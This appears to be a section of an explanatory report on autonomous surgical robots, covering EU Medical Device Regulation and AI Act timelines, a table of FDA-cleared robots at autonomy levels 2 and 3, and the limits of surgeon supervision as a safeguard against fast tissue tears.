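In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer of a surgical robot to show that the robot is safe and performs as intended. The evidence is checked by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

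These requirements apply to surgical robots from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that later date for AI classified as high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I. This means AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The law firm Gleiss Lutz confirms that medical devices remain fully within the AI Act, although the Commission had proposed to exempt them from much of it. The other postponed date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

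The 2026 regulation also revised the definition of a safety component. The definition includes any component whose failure endangers health, and a retraction policy that can tear tissue meets that condition. It does so even if the manufacturer describes the policy as intended only for automation or convenience, which do not count as safety functions. A force filter built on a fixed formula may not count as AI, but the device rules would still apply to it.

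A robot model on the EU market before August 2028 can remain on sale without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Retraining could count as a significant change if it alters how the robot handles tissue. *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, for systems assessed under the AI Act, changes specified and assessed at the outset do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's approach to planned changes. Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, considers the rules unclear for devices that keep learning after they reach the market.

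Manufacturers should not need separate assessments under the AI Act and medical device law, because one integrated procedure covers both, according to Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. But Team-NB warns that notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, which could cause delays. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already provides equal protection.

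The rules may change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported replacing duplicate requirements for AI-enabled devices with tailored rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants to let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full assessment. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the concern is reasonable for a robot whose behaviour can change with every update.

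Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* explains that the Commission's underlying December 2025 proposal would make regulators more willing to accept computer simulation and bench tests. None of this is law yet.

### Cleared robots that act on their own

Lee and colleagues placed seven of their 49 robots above Level 1:

| Robot | Level | Automated action | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and identifies structures | None cut or grasped by the automated function |
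| CorPath GRX | 2 | Performs set movements that help to navigate devices | Blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes tissue with a water jet | Prostate |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for movement of the surgeon's hand | Knee bone |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | Prostate |
| TSolution One | 3 | Mills bone to a plan for the individual patient | Knee and hip bone |
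| ARTAS iX | 3 | Harvests hair follicles | Scalp |

The AquaBeam comes closest to autonomous soft-tissue surgery, but it does not grasp or stretch the prostate. *Surgery 4.0* also counts stereotactic radiosurgery as autonomous, because a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises. Radiosurgery does not pull on tissue either. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, says Level 3 robots can suture or manipulate tissue autonomously, but none of the three in the table sutures or retracts tissue.

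The count covers clearances from 2015 to 2023, and Shahid and colleagues still relied on it in August 2026. Lee and colleagues do not identify RL in any of the 49 robots. According to FDA documents, two of them, Senhance and Cirq, used machine learning to align the system with the patient's anatomy, move the camera and take measurements. Companies advertised machine learning in three others whose FDA summaries did not mention it. A robot could therefore have a learned component that its public summary does not disclose, but the summaries provide no evidence that the FDA has cleared an RL policy to handle soft tissue.

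### The surgeon as a safeguard

Current Level 2 and Level 3 robots rely on the surgeon to review and choose what they do. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current devices but perhaps not for more autonomous ones. With the AquaBeam, the surgeon can check the treatment plan before the water jet starts. An RL policy chooses each movement from its latest observation, so the surgeon has no complete plan to approve and would have to catch mistakes as they happen.

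A surgeon has too little time to react to a fast tear. If a flap with a stiffness of 500 N/m is under 0.5 N of tension, stretching it another millimetre raises the tension to 1 N. At 10 mm per second, that takes a tenth of a second, while a person typically needs about a quarter of a second to react even to a simple signal. To give the surgeon two seconds, the robot would have to pull at no more than 0.5 mm per second.

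Two seconds may also be optimistic. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers would probably respond faster in an emergency, but those in the study were clearly asked to take over. A surgeon may first have to notice the problem, and a hidden attachment may give no visible sign before it tears.

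Relying on the surgeon is easier to justify when an injury develops slowly or the designers did not foresee the problem. A surgeon who sees the bowel turning pale may have time to release it, and can also recognise unusual anatomy and abandon the automated step. ISO 14971 gives priority to safe design, then protective measures, and only then safety information and training. A manufacturer should therefore limit fast overloads with the mechanism or the filter, and rely on supervision only for hazards that leave the surgeon enough time to respond.

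The AI Act also requires that a human supervisor be able to stop a high-risk system and leave it in a safe state. For a robot holding tissue, the stop button would have to trigger the yielding fallback instead of freezing the gripper.

Automation may also weaken the skills that supervision depends on. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that surgeons gain confidence through routine steps, which robots may take over first. The article also cites a 2026 white paper from SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, that lists clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers as parties that may share liability. Holding surgeons legally responsible would not give them more time to prevent a tear.

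A manufacturer that lists supervision as a risk control should test it the way it tests the filter. Surgeons could supervise long runs on specimens while testers introduce faults without warning, such as a stiff attachment or a misplaced no-go zone, and time each handover. The slowest responses matter most. The trials should include surgeons who have not operated by hand for several months.
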